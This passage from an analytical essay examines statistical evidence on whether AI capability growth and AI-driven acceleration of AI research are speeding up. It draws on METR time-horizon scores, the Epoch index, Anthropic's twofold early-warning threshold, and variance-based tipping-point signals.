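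The flat part of the scale cannot have caused all of the acceleration. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already above it in February 2025, with a horizon of one hour. Over the next year, up to Opus 4.6, horizons grew at about 2.6 a year, or 2.1 on private tasks alone (own calculation). Both rates are well above 1.29, although a single year is weak evidence against luck.

### Separating measurement error from process noise

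METR's confidence intervals roughly indicate the random error in each score. The 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which implies a standard error of 0.37 on a natural-log scale. That equals about seven weeks of growth at 2.86 log units a year. The standard errors for GPT-5, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are 0.36, 0.25 and 0.31.

In order of release, these four models improve at an average rate of 2.24 log units a year. The three steps between them differ from that trend by +0.39, −0.12 and −0.27 log units. Independent measurement errors alone would typically produce differences of 0.40, 0.44 and 0.52, so the steps show no sign of process noise. But all the models attempt the same tasks, so their errors are not independent. A task set that happens to suit AI raises every score, and this shared error partly cancels when the models are compared. If the errors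 cancelled completely, the scatter would imply a process volatility of about 0.8 (own calculations).

A state-space model separates the two kinds of noise by how long they last. It has one equation for the true level, x, and one for the score, y:

x(t + Δ) = x(t) + gΔ + shock, with variance σ²Δ

y = x + error, with variance s²

A shock affects every later score, while a measurement error affects only one. The variance of the change between two scores is σ²Δ + 2s². With σ = 0.5 and s = 0.33, shocks account for 22 per cent of that variance when the models are released three months apart and 53 per cent when they are released a year apart (own calculation). Scores from models released close together therefore help estimate s, and those from models released further apart help estimate σ.

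The usual way to fit such a model is the Kalman filter, which takes the scores in order of release. For each one, it forecasts x, compares the forecast with the score, and moves its estimate of x part of the way towards the score. If the forecast has a standard error of 0.4 and the score has one of 0.35, the estimate moves 57 per cent of the way.

To test for acceleration, a modeller would let the growth rate depend on the level, as in g = g₀e^(ψx), and estimate ψ. A lucky jump raises the later growth rate if ψ is positive and has no effect on it if ψ is zero. The model also needs a term for errors that all scores share. METR's January series has only eleven models that were state of the art on release, too few to estimate σ, s and ψ with any precision.

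### Newer scores and a second index

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks used until mid-2026. It also says that an exponential fits the scores from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, but that period ends before much of the recent fast growth.

In a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extend METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models remain weaker at work that requires judgement, and METR staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

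The Epoch Capabilities Index does not depend on human working times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. Epoch AI later estimated a rate of 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. The index's growth therefore sped up once and has since been steady, which looks more like a single change in methods than a loop that keeps accelerating.

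Both series show faster growth from 2024, so a fault in either test is a less likely explanation. Their agreement does little to rule out luck, because they measure many of the same models and the same laboratories' luck affects both. For luck alone to explain the change in Epoch's index, σ would have to be about 4.7 points, or a third of current yearly growth (own calculation).

### Measuring the speed-up of research

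Measuring how much AI speeds up research is a more direct test than capability scores, which cannot show why growth changed. Anthropic uses a sustained twofold acceleration as an early-warning threshold for automated research.

Requiring the acceleration to last reduces false alarms but uses up time. Suppose normal growth is 1 a year, with σ = 0.5. The table shows how often luck alone would at least double the average growth rate over a given period. The last column shows how long the loop with ψ = 0.2 has left when its average growth rate reaches twice the starting rate.

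| Length of period | Chance that luck doubles growth | Time left before a real explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.9% | 2.3 years |
| 1 year | 2.3% | 2.0 years |
| 2 years | 0.2% | 1.6 years |

*Own calculation, with no noise in the last column.*

In this example, waiting for two years of evidence instead of one takes about five months longer and cuts the risk of a false alarm by 90%.

Anthropic is now close to its threshold. In its public August risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below twofold and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the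 threshold, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

METR staff also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports this estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

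That interval excludes steady growth, but it depends on how METR analyses the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across other choices of method, and 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One good year could also explain much of the result. If the index follows a random walk with a volatility of at least 36 per cent of the normal growth rate, luck could explain the gap at the 5 per cent level (own calculation). The fastest-improving technologies in the cost data had volatilities of about 50 to 100 per cent of their growth rates. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

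METR bases its case on more than the trend. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of it. AI alone would then account for a speed-up of about 1.7-fold (own calculation). Staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats those answers as very weak evidence. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the company's own analysis within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

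The steady Epoch index and the acceleration at Anthropic may both be real. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that Anthropic's public models alone fit a single step up at Claude Mythos. The evidence for continuing acceleration comes from unreleased models, which Epoch's index does not cover.

By contrast, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds from OpenAI's internal records that the length of real research tasks the company's AI could complete at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implied. Real work is a better guide than benchmarks to whether AI is speeding up AI research. But this comparison covers only four months, and with σ = 0.5, the standard error of a growth rate over that period is almost 0.9 a year (own calculation).

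Controlled experiments would give an answer sooner than any trend. Suppose a laboratory randomly assigned 400 research tasks, half with AI help and half without, and the logarithm of completion time had a standard deviation of 1. The estimated speed-up would have a standard error of 0.1. It would take nine years to reach that precision from a trend with σ = 0.3 (own calculation). But the experiment would measure only the speed of individual tasks, and faster tasks do not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

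### Rising variance as a warning

In 2009, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues described statistical signs that a system may be close to a tipping point. After a disturbance, a stable system returns to its resting state at a rate κ (kappa). Near many kinds of tipping point this return slows, so the effects of successive shocks accumulate. In the simplest model, the variance around the resting state is σ²/(2κ), where σ is the size of the shocks, and values one year apart have a correlation of e^(−κ). If κ falls from 1 to 0.25 a year, the variance quadruples and the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.78 (own calculation).

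This method does not apply to the level of AI capability, which has no resting state at present, but it might apply to the growth rate. While the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, a burst of progress after a breakthrough should fade. As the feedback strengthens, later bursts should last longer and grow larger, as cascades of ideas do when R approaches 1.

Several harmless changes would produce the same signs. Larger shocks raise the variance even if κ stays the same, and longer-lasting shocks raise the correlation. In the cost data, technologies that improved faster were also more volatile, so variance in AI progress might rise only because growth had sped up. A flat stretch in a test's scale, like the one Fithian found, can also turn small improvements into large swings in the score.

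Short records make false alarms hard to tell from real warnings. With ten observations before a suspected change and ten after it, the variance must more than triple for the increase to be significant at the 5 per cent level (own calculation). The method can also miss a takeoff, because a single large breakthrough could push the system past the threshold before the variance rises.
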